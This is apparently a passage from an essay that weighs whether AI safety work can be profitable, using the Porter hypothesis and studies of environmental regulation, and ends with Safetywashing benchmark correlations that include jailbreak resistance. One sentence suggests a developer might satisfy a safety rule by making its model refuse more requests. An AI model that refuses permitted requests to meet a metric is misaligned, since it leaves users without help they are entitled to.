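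*A Theoretical Foundation of the Porter Hypothesis* (Ambec and Barla, 2001) presents another model, in which the owner still maximises profit but knows less than the manager. A rule can make the firm more profitable by reducing what this ignorance costs the owner. The manager knows whether a research project has produced a cleaner and more productive technology, and expects a bonus for reporting a success. The owner could offer a smaller bonus if the manager believed that reporting a failure would lead to a production cut, because the manager's pay depends on output. But the cut would also hurt the owner, so the manager doesn't expect it to happen. A pollution tax or limit makes the cut believable, because a firm stuck with the dirty technology would then have to produce less. The firm gains if it saves more on bonuses than it spends on complying.

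In a model by Robert Mohr, a firm that pays for an innovation doesn't collect all the gains, because some spill over to its competitors. A new technology works better as the whole industry gains experience with it, so no firm wants to go first and pay for the early mistakes. As an invented example, suppose two firms could adopt a cleaner process that costs $10m in early mistakes and then saves each firm $8m. A firm that goes first alone loses $2m, while its rival learns from the mistakes and gains $8m. If both adopt together and share the cost of learning, each gains $3m. But each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither adopts the process. A rule requiring both to adopt it would make both richer.

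Firms can get stuck in a similar way when customers cannot see what they are buying. If a clean product looks just like a dirty one, its maker cannot charge more for it, and fierce competition leaves only dirty products on sale. Ambec and colleagues review several models of this problem. In one, customers eventually learn which products are clean, but too late to reward the firm that invested first. A rule that makes every firm invest removes the disadvantage of going first. A trustworthy label can also solve the problem, even if only some firms carry it.

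These models show that the Porter hypothesis is logically possible, but only under fairly demanding conditions. Ambec and Barla conclude that, for it to hold when firms maximise profit, the market must have a second fault besides pollution, and the rule must happen to correct that fault in the firms' favour. Wagner (2003), in *The Porter Hypothesis Revisited*, reports a related argument by Landis Gabel and Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné that cheap improvements are most likely in a firm that is far from best practice, has a light compliance burden and can catch up at little cost.

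A rule can also raise productivity without raising profit. In a model by Anastasios Xepapadeas and Aart de Zeeuw, which Wagner also covers, a tax on emissions makes firms retire old equipment sooner. The remaining equipment is more productive on average, but the firms are smaller and earn less. In a study that measured only productivity, this result would look like support for the strong version.

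### AI safety without a binding rule

Porter's mechanism starts with a binding rule, but no such rule backs the plan to make interpretability profitable. Goodfire and similar companies can show developers where training goes wrong, which serves the first two of the six purposes, and demanding customers can supply some of the pressure described in the fourth. But a voluntary plan can't stop a competitor from saving money by leaving the technique out. Unlike a binding rule, it also couldn't keep a technique in use that recovered only, say, 60% of its cost.

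Green Lights is the closest precedent, because it was voluntary too. It suggests that information and some persuasion can be enough to get firms to act when acting is profitable. However, participating firms were buying lighting that already worked, and they could estimate the saving from their electricity bills. An AI developer can't look up what it would earn from understanding its model better. Green Lights also didn't limit anyone's pollution, so it is evidence that firms overlook savings, but little evidence about whether a constraint pays for itself.

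The objection by Palmer and colleagues therefore returns in a stronger form. If interpretability pays, why would AI developers even need persuading?

One answer is that the technology is new. The joke about the $10 bill depends on people having had time to walk down the street, and Porter and van der Linde made a similar point about firms that were still inexperienced with environmental problems. But those firms had treated pollution as a side issue, whereas an AI developer sells the behaviour of its models. Resources for the Future also argued that managers find it easier to ignore savings when competition is weak, and competition between AI developers is intense. Developers have probably thought about making their models work better, but nobody yet seems to know which interpretability methods would do it. If so, the commercial value of these methods is a research question, and developers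 would probably adopt one quickly once somebody had shown that it was profitable.

Developers have good reason to underinvest in research that rivals can copy. If a developer spends years learning how to find and repair faults inside a model and then publishes the method, its rivals get much of the benefit for free. The developer could keep the method secret, but then other companies' models would be no safer. A specialist supplier can solve part of this problem without a law by selling the same tool to several developers, which spreads the cost of inventing it.

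Copying by rivals matters much less once the method exists. When every developer has it, competition may pass most of the gain on to customers, but a developer that stopped using it would fall behind. Spillovers can therefore explain why developing interpretability tools needs grants or shared funding, but not why a developer would refuse a finished tool that earned more than it cost.

Long delays are another possible explanation. Suppose a research programme costs $10m today and returns $30m in eight years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the return is worth about $14m today and the programme is profitable, but at 20% it is worth about $7m and the programme loses money. A developer that thinks the next two years will decide the race may apply an even higher rate. Resources for the Future made the same point about green technology, and noted that a firm can abandon a promising project for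 rational reasons.

If a developer won't fund research on a safety method because the payoff would come too late, the research is unprofitable at the developer's own discount rate. Persuasion won't help unless it changes the developer's view of the future. A patient funder could pay for the research instead, and the developer could adopt the method once it is ready. From then on, the method would still have to earn more than it costs to run, or something other than profit would have to keep it in use.

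Customers' ignorance may be the explanation that fits AI best. Buyers can't easily tell whether a developer has carefully examined a model's internal activity or only tested its answers. A developer that does the extra work may be unable to charge for it, even if customers would gladly pay for the result. An independent test or certificate that buyers trusted could change this without being mandatory for every developer, but it would help only with the kinds of safety that buyers care about.

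These points make it plausible that developers spend too little on interpretability even if it would eventually be profitable, but they are not evidence that it will be. Developers would probably need persuading whether interpretability is a good investment that they cannot yet judge or a bad one.

### Is unsafe behaviour a kind of waste?

Porter's argument depends on pollution being wasted material, so that a firm that prevents it has more to sell. Some unsafe AI behaviour fits this description well. Producing an answer that contains a false statement uses computing power on something the customer can't use. If a safety technique raises the share of tasks an AI agent completes properly from 90% to 95%, the developer gets 5.6% more usable work from roughly the same computing power. This is very close to a process offset. For comparison, INFORM found an average yield increase of 7% in the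 20 chemical-plant projects for which it had figures.

Preventing a rare catastrophic failure recovers almost no waste for the developer. If an agent does something disastrous once in ten million tasks, a technique that prevents it gives the developer one more usable task in ten million. The benefit is the avoided disaster, and most of that benefit goes to people other than the developer and its customers.

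Misuse fits even less well, because a model that gives a criminal clear and accurate instructions has wasted nothing and has done exactly what its customer wanted. The economist Richard Schmalensee raised a similar problem for Porter. Nitrogen oxides, a common air pollutant, often come from efficient combustion, so they can be a sign that an engine is working well. Porter and van der Linde dismissed this as "an anomaly, not the rule". It may be closer to the rule for AI, at least for dangerous abilities, because the same knowledge that lets a model help a chemist can also let it help a poisoner.

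The comparison might still hold indirectly if rare failures and common ones have the same causes. Porter and van der Linde argued that waste carries information about faults in a product or process. They cite a study of ten manufacturers of printed circuit boards, in which pollution-control staff initiated 13 of 33 major changes to the production process. Twelve of those 13 reduced costs and eight improved quality. Similarly, a researcher using interpretability to investigate one alarming answer might find a fault in training that also causes thousands of ordinary mistakes, which customers would pay to have fixed. If the alarming answer has a separate cause, fixing it makes the model safer but earns the developer almost nothing.

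## What studies of environmental rules found

Dow's caustic soda case shows that an environmental rule can pay for itself, but not how often this happens. To find out, economists have compared firms under strict and lenient rules in many countries. They have good evidence that rules lead firms to innovate, but most of their estimates do not show that regulated firms end up better off.

### Rules and innovation

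Economists usually measure innovation by counting patents or adding up firms' spending on research and development (R&D). The strictness of a rule is harder to measure. Many studies use firms' spending on pollution control, but this is only a rough guide because a firm with an old factory may have to spend a lot even under a lenient rule.

Jaffe and Palmer studied American manufacturing and found that when spending on pollution control rose by 1%, R&D spending rose by 0.15%. In an industry that spends $100m a year on each, a $10m rise in pollution control spending would be accompanied by only $1.5m more R&D spending. They found no clear link between pollution control spending and the number of patents.

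Jaffe and Palmer counted patents of every kind, so they could easily have missed a small increase in those for cleaner technology. Researchers who counted only environmental patents did find a link. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2007) describes two such studies. Brunnermeier and Cohen found a small positive link in American data. David Popp found that patents on the relevant technologies rose sharply soon after the United States limited sulphur dioxide, and again after Germany and Japan limited nitrogen oxides.

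The European Union's carbon market allows a better comparison because it covers some firms but not other similar ones. It limits the carbon emissions of about 12,000 industrial sites and lets their owners trade permits to emit. According to a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, the market increased low-carbon innovation at the firms it covers by 30% relative to a control group.

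More environmental innovation can mean less innovation of other kinds. Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe a study of about 3,000 firms in the car industry, which developed more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology when fuel prices rose. Almost all of this replaced work on combustion engines. American paper mills also invested less in productivity when they had to reduce pollution. The evidence is mixed, though, because the study of the carbon market found no such substitution. Lanoie and colleagues found that strict rules made firms more likely to have a budget for environmental R&D, but found no clear effect on total R&D.

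Recent reviews support the weak version. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 58 papers, reports that environmental rules generally increase green innovation. *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) examined the 84 most cited papers on the hypothesis from 2016 to 2022. Those papers confirmed the weak version most often and rejected the strong and narrow versions far more often.

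If AI follows the same pattern, some of the safety research that pressure produces may replace other work, since a developer has only so many good researchers and so much computing power. The lost work would be part of the alignment tax, even if it never appeared in the safety budget.

### Productivity at regulated firms

Tests of the strong version usually measure total factor productivity, which is a firm's output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials it uses. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, use a simple model to show why a rule tends to lower it. In their model, a factory's measured productivity is

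A · m^α · n^(1−α)

Here m and n are the shares of the factory's labour and equipment that contribute to its output, α is the weight of labour in production, and A describes how good the factory's technology is. Suppose complying with a rule takes 5% of both the labour and the equipment. Then m and n fall from 1 to 0.95, and productivity falls by 5%. For the strong version to hold, the rule must also lead the factory to improve its technology, A, by more than about 5.3%.

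Early studies found large losses. Gollop and Roberts (1983) looked at 56 American power companies that burned fossil fuels, and estimated that limits on sulphur dioxide reduced their productivity growth by 44% between 1973 and 1979. For example, productivity that would have grown by 1% a year grew by about 0.56% instead. Most of the early studies used small samples, as Dechezleprêtre and Sato point out.

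Greenstone and colleagues used a much larger dataset, with nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993. Under the Clean Air Act, the government decides county by county whether the air meets national limits for carbon monoxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and airborne particles. If a county exceeds the limit for a pollutant, factories there that emit that pollutant face much stricter rules. Greenstone and colleagues could therefore compare the same factories in years with and without the stricter rules, and polluting factories with cleaner ones in the same county.

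The stricter rules were associated with a 2.6% fall in productivity at polluting factories that stayed open. This figure is probably too low, because factories may have raised their prices to cover the cost, which inflates output measured in dollars, and the factories whose productivity fell most may have closed. After correcting for both problems, Greenstone and colleagues estimated the loss at 4.8%, or about $21bn a year in 2010 prices. That is equal to 8.8% of the manufacturing sector's profits.

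The losses were largest under the ozone rules, but the carbon monoxide rules seemed to raise productivity, especially at oil refineries. Greenstone and colleagues do not explain why. Most of the rules in this period required factories to install particular equipment, so Porter's defence, that the rules were badly designed, applies to this study too.

*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compares factories just upstream of water-quality stations on China's main rivers with factories just downstream. Each station can detect pollution only from upstream. In 2003 the central government began to consider the stations' readings when promoting local officials, which gave those officials a strong reason to make the upstream factories clean up but little reason to make the downstream ones do so.

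He and colleagues found that polluting firms just upstream of a monitoring station were more than 24% less productive than those just downstream. The upstream firms also emitted more than 57% less. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003, was absent in industries that don't pollute, and came mostly from cities whose leaders had a chance of promotion. This pattern makes it very likely that enforcement caused the loss, rather than some other difference between the two sides of a station.

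A 24% productivity loss wiped out about two years of normal gains for Chinese manufacturers at the time. It is far larger than the American estimate, probably because the pressure was so intense. Local governments threatened to shut firms down unless they invested in treatment equipment and cleaner processes, which increased the firms' inputs but hardly raised their output. A forced clean-up can therefore cause a large loss, but a typical rule should cause a much smaller one.

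### Delayed gains and stronger firms

Some studies found that regulated firms did become more productive, often after a delay. Berman and Bui (2001) studied oil refineries around Los Angeles, which faced some of the strictest air pollution rules in the United States. The refineries' productivity fell at first as the rules tightened between 1979 and 1992, but after a few years they were significantly more productive than refineries elsewhere in the country.

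Ambec and colleagues describe a similar pattern in 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec. Stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year and raised it slightly in the second. The gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the first-year loss, and were larger in industries that faced more outside competition. A study that compared rules with productivity in the same year would show only the loss.

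In *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, Lu and Pless (2025) found productivity gains in China, in contrast to the large losses along its rivers. In 1998 the government required firms in about half of the country's prefectures to adopt pollution controls or cleaner technology to reduce sulphur dioxide. Lu and Pless compared these firms with firms in the other prefectures, using data from 1996 to 2006. In cleaner industries, productivity at the regulated firms rose by 5% relative to unregulated ones, while in heavily polluting industries it stayed about the same.

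Part of the gain came from firms that bought modern machinery and improved their processes. The rest came from less productive firms closing and more productive ones taking over their share of workers, capital and sales. The gains were concentrated in private firms, and state-owned firms did not improve as much. The two Chinese studies conflict less than they first appear to, because He and colleagues looked at polluting firms under heavy pressure, whereas Lu and Pless found their gains where complying was fairly cheap.

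A firm's own strength seems to matter as well. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises work by Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer (2017), who used more than a million yearly observations of firms in 11 countries between 2000 and 2009. They combined these with an index of how strict each country's environmental policies were, and gave a change in policy more weight in industries that pollute more. In their main estimate, the effect of stricter policy on a firm's productivity growth is proportional to

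0.34 − 0.15 × gap

where the gap measures how far the firm is behind the most productive firms in its industry. The effect is positive for the leaders, shrinks as the gap widens and becomes negative once the gap passes about 2.3. In practice, the most productive fifth of firms gained and the least productive half lost, with no clear effect on those in between.

Benatti, Groiss and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, found a similar result for heavy polluters. Stricter policy generally reduced these firms' productivity, and by more than at cleaner firms. But large heavy polluters became more productive, which they attribute to easier access to finance and a greater ability to innovate. They conclude that the Porter hypothesis does not hold in general.

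Both studies count against the idea that firms far from best practice have the most to gain from a rule. These firms may have more waste to eliminate, but they seem to lack the money or skill to eliminate it. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because the leading developers have large budgets and very capable researchers. However, the firms in these studies had to comply. If they had been free to choose, even a firm that could gain by complying might have chosen a better investment instead.

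### From strict rules to profits

To show whether rules cause profitable innovation, a study has to measure both innovation and productivity, because a firm can innovate without becoming more productive or become more productive for other reasons. *Environmental Regulation and Competitiveness* (Rubashkina, Galeotti and Verdolini, 2014) measured both for European manufacturing between 1997 and 2009. Stricter rules led to more patents but had no clear effect on productivity.

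In a 2011 journal article, Lanoie and colleagues went further and tested both whether environmental rules affected R&D and whether that R&D affected profits. They used a 2003 postal survey of about 4,200 factories and other facilities in the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Hungary and Norway. Managers reported how strict their environmental rules were and whether they had a budget for environmental R&D. Only about 9% had one. They also rated their business results over the previous three years on a five-point scale, from large losses to revenue well above costs.

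A simple comparison of facilities with and without such a budget would be misleading, because a well-run firm may both do more research and earn more. Lanoie and colleagues therefore predicted each facility's R&D partly from how common these budgets were in the same industry and country. They then estimated how the predicted R&D and the rules themselves affected business results. Very strict rules, as opposed to moderately strict ones, had two effects:

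- Through innovation, they improved business results. The effect of strict rules on R&D was 0.247 and the effect of R&D on business results was 0.226, which multiply to about 0.06.
- Directly, they worsened business results by about 0.14.

The net effect is 0.06 − 0.14, or about −0.08. These numbers are on a statistical scale, not percentages of profit, but they can be compared with each other. Innovation recovered only about 40% of what the rules cost.

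The evidence for the offset is fairly weak. The link between environmental R&D and profits only just passes a lenient statistical test, and it disappears when Lanoie and colleagues use total R&D or sales instead. The estimate of the loss may be biased, because managers of struggling factories may be more inclined to call the rules strict. Three years may also be too short for gains like those in Quebec to appear.

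If the result is right, a rule's direct cost overstates its net cost. A safety technique with the same balance of costs and benefits would cost an AI developer less than budgeted, but would still not be profitable.

### When a country gains but its firms do not

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications of how environmental rules affect productivity or competitiveness. The estimates varied widely, and some were positive and others negative. Most often they were statistically insignificant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced the measured effect. Positive results were more likely for states, regions and countries than for facilities, firms or industries.

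A rule may have an effect even when a study finds no statistically significant one. In the United States in 2005, environmental rules cost the average manufacturer only about 0.4% of its sales, and about 1% in industries such as steel, paper and oil refining. Researchers would struggle to detect a gain or loss of that size among everything else that affects a firm. Still, the studies suggest that most environmental rules neither ruin firms nor make them much richer.

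Cohen and Tubb consider their results consistent with the strong version, in the sense that strict but flexible rules can make a country more competitive over time. Dechezleprêtre and Sato had concluded a year earlier that there was no empirical evidence of rules making firms more competitive through innovation. Both conclusions can be true, because a country can gain from a rule that costs its firms money.

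One way a rule can raise an industry's productivity is by moving production to more productive firms. In an invented example, two firms have 100 workers each, and one makes 120 units a day while the other makes 80, so the industry averages one unit per worker. A new rule reduces output per worker by 3% at both firms. The weaker firm can no longer cover its costs and closes, and the better firm hires its workers. All 200 workers now make 1.164 units a day each, so the industry's productivity has risen by about 16%, although the rule made neither firm more productive.

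Albrizio and colleagues found that half of the firms lost productivity when policy became stricter, but no industry did. Firms far behind the leaders were also less likely to survive. Workers do not always move smoothly to new jobs. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite an American study in which the average worker in a newly regulated industry lost earnings equal to 20% of their previous pay, mostly through unemployment.

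Knowledge can also spread to firms that the rule doesn't cover. Later patents cite clean-technology inventions more often than the fossil-fuel inventions they replace, which suggests that other firms find the clean inventions more useful. Lee and Yim found that environmental policies in one country improved green innovation, productivity and economic growth in other countries.

A country also gets the benefit the rule was meant to provide. According to an estimate cited by He and colleagues, the improvement in China's rivers between 2002 and 2007 would reduce the national rate of digestive cancer by 5.8%. This large gain does not appear in the productivity of a factory upstream of a monitoring station. A rule can therefore be well worth having even if the strong version is false.

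The survival claim is about the profit of the company that uses a technique, so gains to the country or the industry do little to support it. A strict safety rule might drive weak AI developers out of business and raise the average quality of those that remain, without making the technique profitable for any of them.

A developer that voluntarily adopts a safety technique competes with rivals that do not bear its cost. The environmental studies closest to this situation compare regulated firms with unregulated ones nearby. Greenstone and colleagues and He and colleagues both found clear losses among the regulated firms, but Lu and Pless did not.

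### Flexible and prescriptive rules

According to the narrow version, firms innovate more when a rule lets them decide how to comply. Economists often test this by comparing market-based policies, such as pollution taxes and tradable permits, with standards. A firm that pays a tax on its emissions has a reason to keep reducing them, while a firm that already meets a standard has no such reason to go further.

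But standards can be flexible too. A performance standard limits emissions and leaves the method to the firm, while a technology standard requires particular equipment. Lanoie and colleagues found that facilities were more likely to have an environmental R&D budget if performance standards were important to them. Technology standards had no clear effect. Taxes had none either, possibly because few governments used them and those that did kept them low.

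*Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) found that private firms spent about 38% more on environmental R&D when market-based policies became one point stricter on an OECD index. Stricter standards had no clear effect. The sample was small, with 176 yearly observations from 14 countries between 1990 and 2015, and at least one country contributed only a single year. The study also grouped performance standards, which are more flexible, with other standards, so its results don't show whether performance standards worked.

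Herzer counts only five earlier tests of the narrow version, and their results conflict. One, by Lanoie and colleagues, supports performance standards, and another supports market-based policies. Two found that non-market policies increased green patents but market-based policies did not. The fifth found that strict market-based policies were associated with fewer green patents. Herzer attributes some of the disagreement to an older version of the index, which counted clean-energy subsidies as market-based policies and government research funding as a non-market policy.

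*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* reports support for the narrow version, but also reports that prescriptive rules were the most consistent and effective at increasing green innovation. These findings are hard to reconcile, so the paper does not settle the matter.

The American rules on sulphur dioxide show why the number of patents can be a poor test of the narrow version. The old rules required power stations to remove 70% or 90% of the sulphur from their smoke, depending on the coal, and gave them no reason to remove more. A 1990 law replaced these rules with tradable permits. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that patenting then fell, which seems to count against that version. But complying turned out to be much cheaper than expected. Many firms switched to coal with less sulphur, found better ways to blend fuels or improved their existing equipment.

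A flexible rule may therefore work well because it lets firms comply without inventing anything. That is good for the firms, but a similar rule for AI might not produce better safety techniques, if that is the aim. A developer that must keep dangerous answers below a certain rate might invest in interpretability, or it might make its model refuse more requests. Both would satisfy the rule, and refusing may be cheaper.

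The evidence is somewhat better for productivity than for innovation. Albrizio and colleagues found that market-based policies harmed productivity less than other policies did, or raised it more. Benatti and colleagues found that support for new technology could also raise productivity, which favours AE Studio's proposal for grants. But Herzer found that such support had no clear effect on private environmental R&D.

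### What the environmental evidence predicts for AI

AI developers differ from factories in many ways, so the predictions in this table hold only if the environmental pattern carries over.

| Version | Verdict | Strength of evidence | Prediction for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Mostly confirmed for environmental innovation, less clear for innovation as a whole | Strong, with similar results in many countries | Pressure to be safe leads to more safety research and cheaper techniques, perhaps at the expense of other research |
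| Strong, for the regulated firm | Not true in general, though some productive or large firms gain | Moderate, with large studies but mixed results and many prescriptive rules | Safety requirements usually bring no clear gain in profit and often a small loss, but the strongest developers may benefit |
| Strong, for a country or region | Sometimes true | Fairly weak, because most estimates are still insignificant | The industry may become more productive as weak developers leave, even if the technique itself does not pay |
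| Narrow | Unsettled | Weak, with few tests and conflicting results | Rules that set a result may cost developers less than rules that require a method, but may not produce more safety research |

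## What selection does to the evidence and to the techniques

A selection effect is a pattern caused by which cases, firms or techniques remain to be observed, rather than by a change in any of them. For example, if an industry's least productive firms close, its average productivity rises even though no firm has improved. Selection can also make strict rules look more profitable than they are, because firms that saved money under a rule have more reason to publicize their results than firms that only paid to comply. If safety techniques must be profitable to survive competition, the ones that survive may not be the ones that protect people best.

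### Which cases people report

One of Porter and van der Linde's success stories was a New Jersey dye plant owned by the chemical company Ciba-Geigy. New environmental standards led the company to re-examine its wastewater. It replaced the iron used in one step with a chemical that left no sludge, and stopped potentially toxic product from escaping into the water. Yield rose by 40% and the plant saved $740,000 a year. According to a footnote, the plant eventually closed.

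Porter and van der Linde don't say why the plant closed, and the closure doesn't show that the changes were a mistake. They argue, fairly, that the case still illustrates how regulatory pressure leads to innovation. But a plant can save money on one process without gaining overall. The plant may have lost more on other environmental requirements than it saved on these two changes, or it may have failed for unrelated reasons.

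In another footnote, Porter and van der Linde conceded that a list of examples, however long, can't replace careful testing across many industries. They relied on cases because they thought nobody could yet measure all the costs and benefits, and they pointed out that no opposing set of case studies existed. The lack of opposing studies is a weak argument, because few people would want to write up a company that installs a filter, pays for it every year and gets nothing back. The strong version would look right if thirty success stories came from 40 regulated firms, but wrong if they came from 4,000.

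INFORM's survey of chemical plants is better evidence because it counted failures too. However, it covered only efforts to prevent waste, not the treatment equipment that many firms buy to comply with a rule. Its most impressive figures also come from the best-documented efforts, and plants may have kept the best records on projects that went well. Yield rose in 68 of the 70 efforts with yield data. Nearly two-thirds of the 38 with payback data recovered their cost within six months, and the average saving of $3.49 a year per dollar spent is based on just 27. The national totals that Palmer and colleagues used include firms that saved nothing, which helps explain why those totals look so much worse.

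Statistical studies can have a similar problem, called publication bias. Journals may prefer clear or surprising results, and researchers may not publish the others. A common check is whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones. Nobody seems to have established how large this bias is in research on the Porter hypothesis. Cohen and Tubb collected many insignificant estimates, which is mildly reassuring because it shows that such results do get published. Lah and Kotnik's review is more exposed to selection because it covers only the most cited papers, and researchers may cite striking results more often than dull ones.

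The same caution applies to lists of AI safety papers. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* describes ten papers in which a technique related to alignment also improved a model's performance, but it doesn't count the techniques that made models worse or had no effect. AE Studio mainly uses the ten examples to refute the assumption that safety always reduces performance. They are enough for that, but they don't show how often safety techniques improve performance.

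Several of the ten are also hard to classify as safety work. In one paper, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions to mathematical problems. In another, they gave models feedback on each step of a calculation, and in a third they had a model repeatedly recombine and refine its answers to planning problems. A developer with no interest in safety would have good reason to try all three. In a fourth, averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between alignment and the model's original abilities. This reduces the alignment tax but doesn't make it negative. One reader of the essay worried that if governments subsidised alignment research, AI companies could collect the money by presenting capability work as safety work.

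### Which firms and machines remain

Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (1998), in *Environmental Policy and Competitiveness*, set out the model mentioned earlier, in which an emissions tax makes a firm more productive but less profitable. Their firm owns machines of different ages. Newer machines cost more to buy, but they produce more and pollute less. With a tax on emissions, a machine of age y earns

p · v(y) − c(y) − τ · s(y)

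a year, where p is the price of the product, v(y) is the machine's output, c(y) is its running cost, τ is the tax rate and s(y) is its emissions. (The letters in this formula and the next are separate from those in the survival condition.) The firm adds up these earnings over the rest of the machine's life and compares the total with the price of the machine.

A higher tax makes every machine less valuable, so the firm keeps fewer machines of every age. The average age of its equipment falls if the machines it gives up are older than average. Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw prove that the average age always falls in a simple version of the model, where running costs are constant and output, emissions and purchase prices change with age at a steady rate.

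Suppose a firm has 50 new machines that make 12 units a day each and 50 old ones that make 8, for an average of 10 units per machine. After the government introduces a tax, the firm scraps 10 of the new machines and 30 of the old ones. The remaining 60 average 10.7 units, so productivity per machine has risen by about 7%, although no machine works better than before and total output has fallen by 36%.

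The firm's profit falls because it could have scrapped the same machines without the tax and chose not to. Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw mention the American steel industry, where environmental rules in the 1970s sped up the scrapping of old plants that were probably still making steel worth more than it cost to produce. The firm recovers some of the loss because the price of its product rises as it sells less, newer equipment is more productive, and the government can reach its emissions target with a lower tax.

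Pollution isn't essential to this result. If older machines cost more to run, any general rise in running costs can also make the firm smaller and more productive.

Regulation can also lead firms to use older equipment. Ambec and colleagues describe work by Feichtinger and others showing that, under different assumptions, an emissions tax can raise the average age of a firm's machines. They also cite a 1993 study that found air pollution rules significantly increased the age of American power companies' equipment in the 1970s. Those rules were stricter for new sources of pollution, so companies had a reason to keep old ones running. An AI safety rule that exempted existing models could similarly encourage developers to keep selling older, less safe ones.

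Selection among firms works in much the same way. Qiu, Zhou and Wei (2017), in *Regulation, Innovation, and Firm Selection*, model firms that differ in how good they are at innovating. A firm's profit is

(A − bq)q − cq²/k − θk

In this model, q is the quantity the firm sells, A and b describe demand, and c rises with the cost of complying with environmental rules. The firm invests k in innovation, which reduces its production costs. Each unit of k costs the firm θ, so a capable firm has a low θ. If each firm has its own market, a firm stays in business only if θ is at most A²/(4c), and a small rise in c makes it invest more only if θ is below A²/(16c).

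The table works this out for three firms when A is 12, b is 1 and c rises from 1 to 1.44.

| Firm | Innovation before | Innovation after | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable (θ = 1) | 5.0 | 5.8 | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Weaker (θ = 16) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Weakest (θ = 30) | 0.10 | Closes | 0.3 | Closes |

A higher compliance cost gives a firm more to save on each unit by innovating, but it also makes the firm produce fewer units. The extra saving outweighs the lower output for more capable firms but not for weaker ones. Regulation therefore increases innovation at only some firms in an industry, as the weak version of the Porter hypothesis predicts, and a study that averages across all of them may find no effect.

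All three firms in the table lose money. When firms compete in the same market, however, the closure of the weakest leaves the others with less competition. If this effect is strong enough, the most capable firms earn more than they did before the rule, as the strong version predicts. The industry's average productivity also rises. The journal version of *Regulation, innovation, and firm selection* adds that strict rules can encourage new firms to enter as well as old ones to leave. *Effects of environmental regulation on firm entry and exit* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses a related model and finds that a stricter rule lowers productivity at every firm, while selection pushes the industry's average up.

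An AI developer can't get this benefit by voluntarily adopting an expensive safety technique, because the capable firms gain only when a rule also raises their rivals' costs.

Improvement and selection can occur together, as they did among the Chinese firms that Lu and Pless studied. The OECD warns that data on individual firms may be unrepresentative and track entry and exit poorly, whereas data on whole industries include the effect of production moving between firms. Data on surviving firms can therefore make a rule look cheaper than it was, one of the problems that Greenstone and colleagues corrected for.

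### Which techniques remain

A simple model shows what could happen if competition selected safety techniques by profit alone. Suppose researchers have invented many techniques, each with one score for how much it protects people and another for how much it adds to a developer's profit. Both scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. Competition keeps only the most profitable 10% of techniques.

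The survivors' average profit score is 1.755. Each extra point of profit comes with r extra points of safety on average, so the survivors' average safety score is 1.755 × r.

| Correlation between safety and profit (r) | Survivors' average safety score | Share of the safest 10% that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 32% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| −0.3 | −0.53 | 3% |

With no correlation, the surviving techniques are no safer than a random sample, and nine in ten of the safest are lost. Even with a correlation of 0.5, about two-thirds of the safest are lost. A technique with a negative score protects people less than the average technique does, but it isn't necessarily harmful.

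The 10% cut-off is arbitrary. If half of all techniques paid for themselves, half of the safest would survive even with no correlation between safety and profit. Real safety scores may also be far from a bell curve. A few techniques might provide most of the protection, and then the outcome would depend on whether those few were profitable. Some techniques may work only in combination, so that losing one makes another useless. The model also assumes that the survival claim is true, and leaves out laws and the convictions of a company's staff.

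The model's fixed list of techniques is perhaps its most important limit. Goodfire and others hope to invent safety techniques that developers will want to buy, which would change both the list and the correlation between profit and safety. The model can't show whether they will succeed, but in it, choosing research projects by their likely profit is a poor way to find the safest techniques unless that correlation is high.

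### How closely safety has tracked capability

Nobody has measured r, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured something related: how often safety properties improved with general capability in the models of the time. It used benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Customers pay for capable models, so a safety property that improves with capability has a good chance of spreading even if nobody pays for safety itself.

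Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

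| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Not discriminating in decisions about people | 33% |
| Stating a level of confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) | −31% |
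| Behaving ethically in text-based adventure games | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues call presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". A company can do this by training a larger model and reporting its higher score on one of these benchmarks.

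The properties near the top of the table are mostly ones that customers want anyway. Resistance to jailbreaks and ignorance of biological weapons mainly protect other people, and more capable models did worse on both. The weapons result is almost true by definition, because a model with more general knowledge tends to know more about weapons. But it also means that the need for protection grows as models improve, and that improvement alone doesn't provide it.

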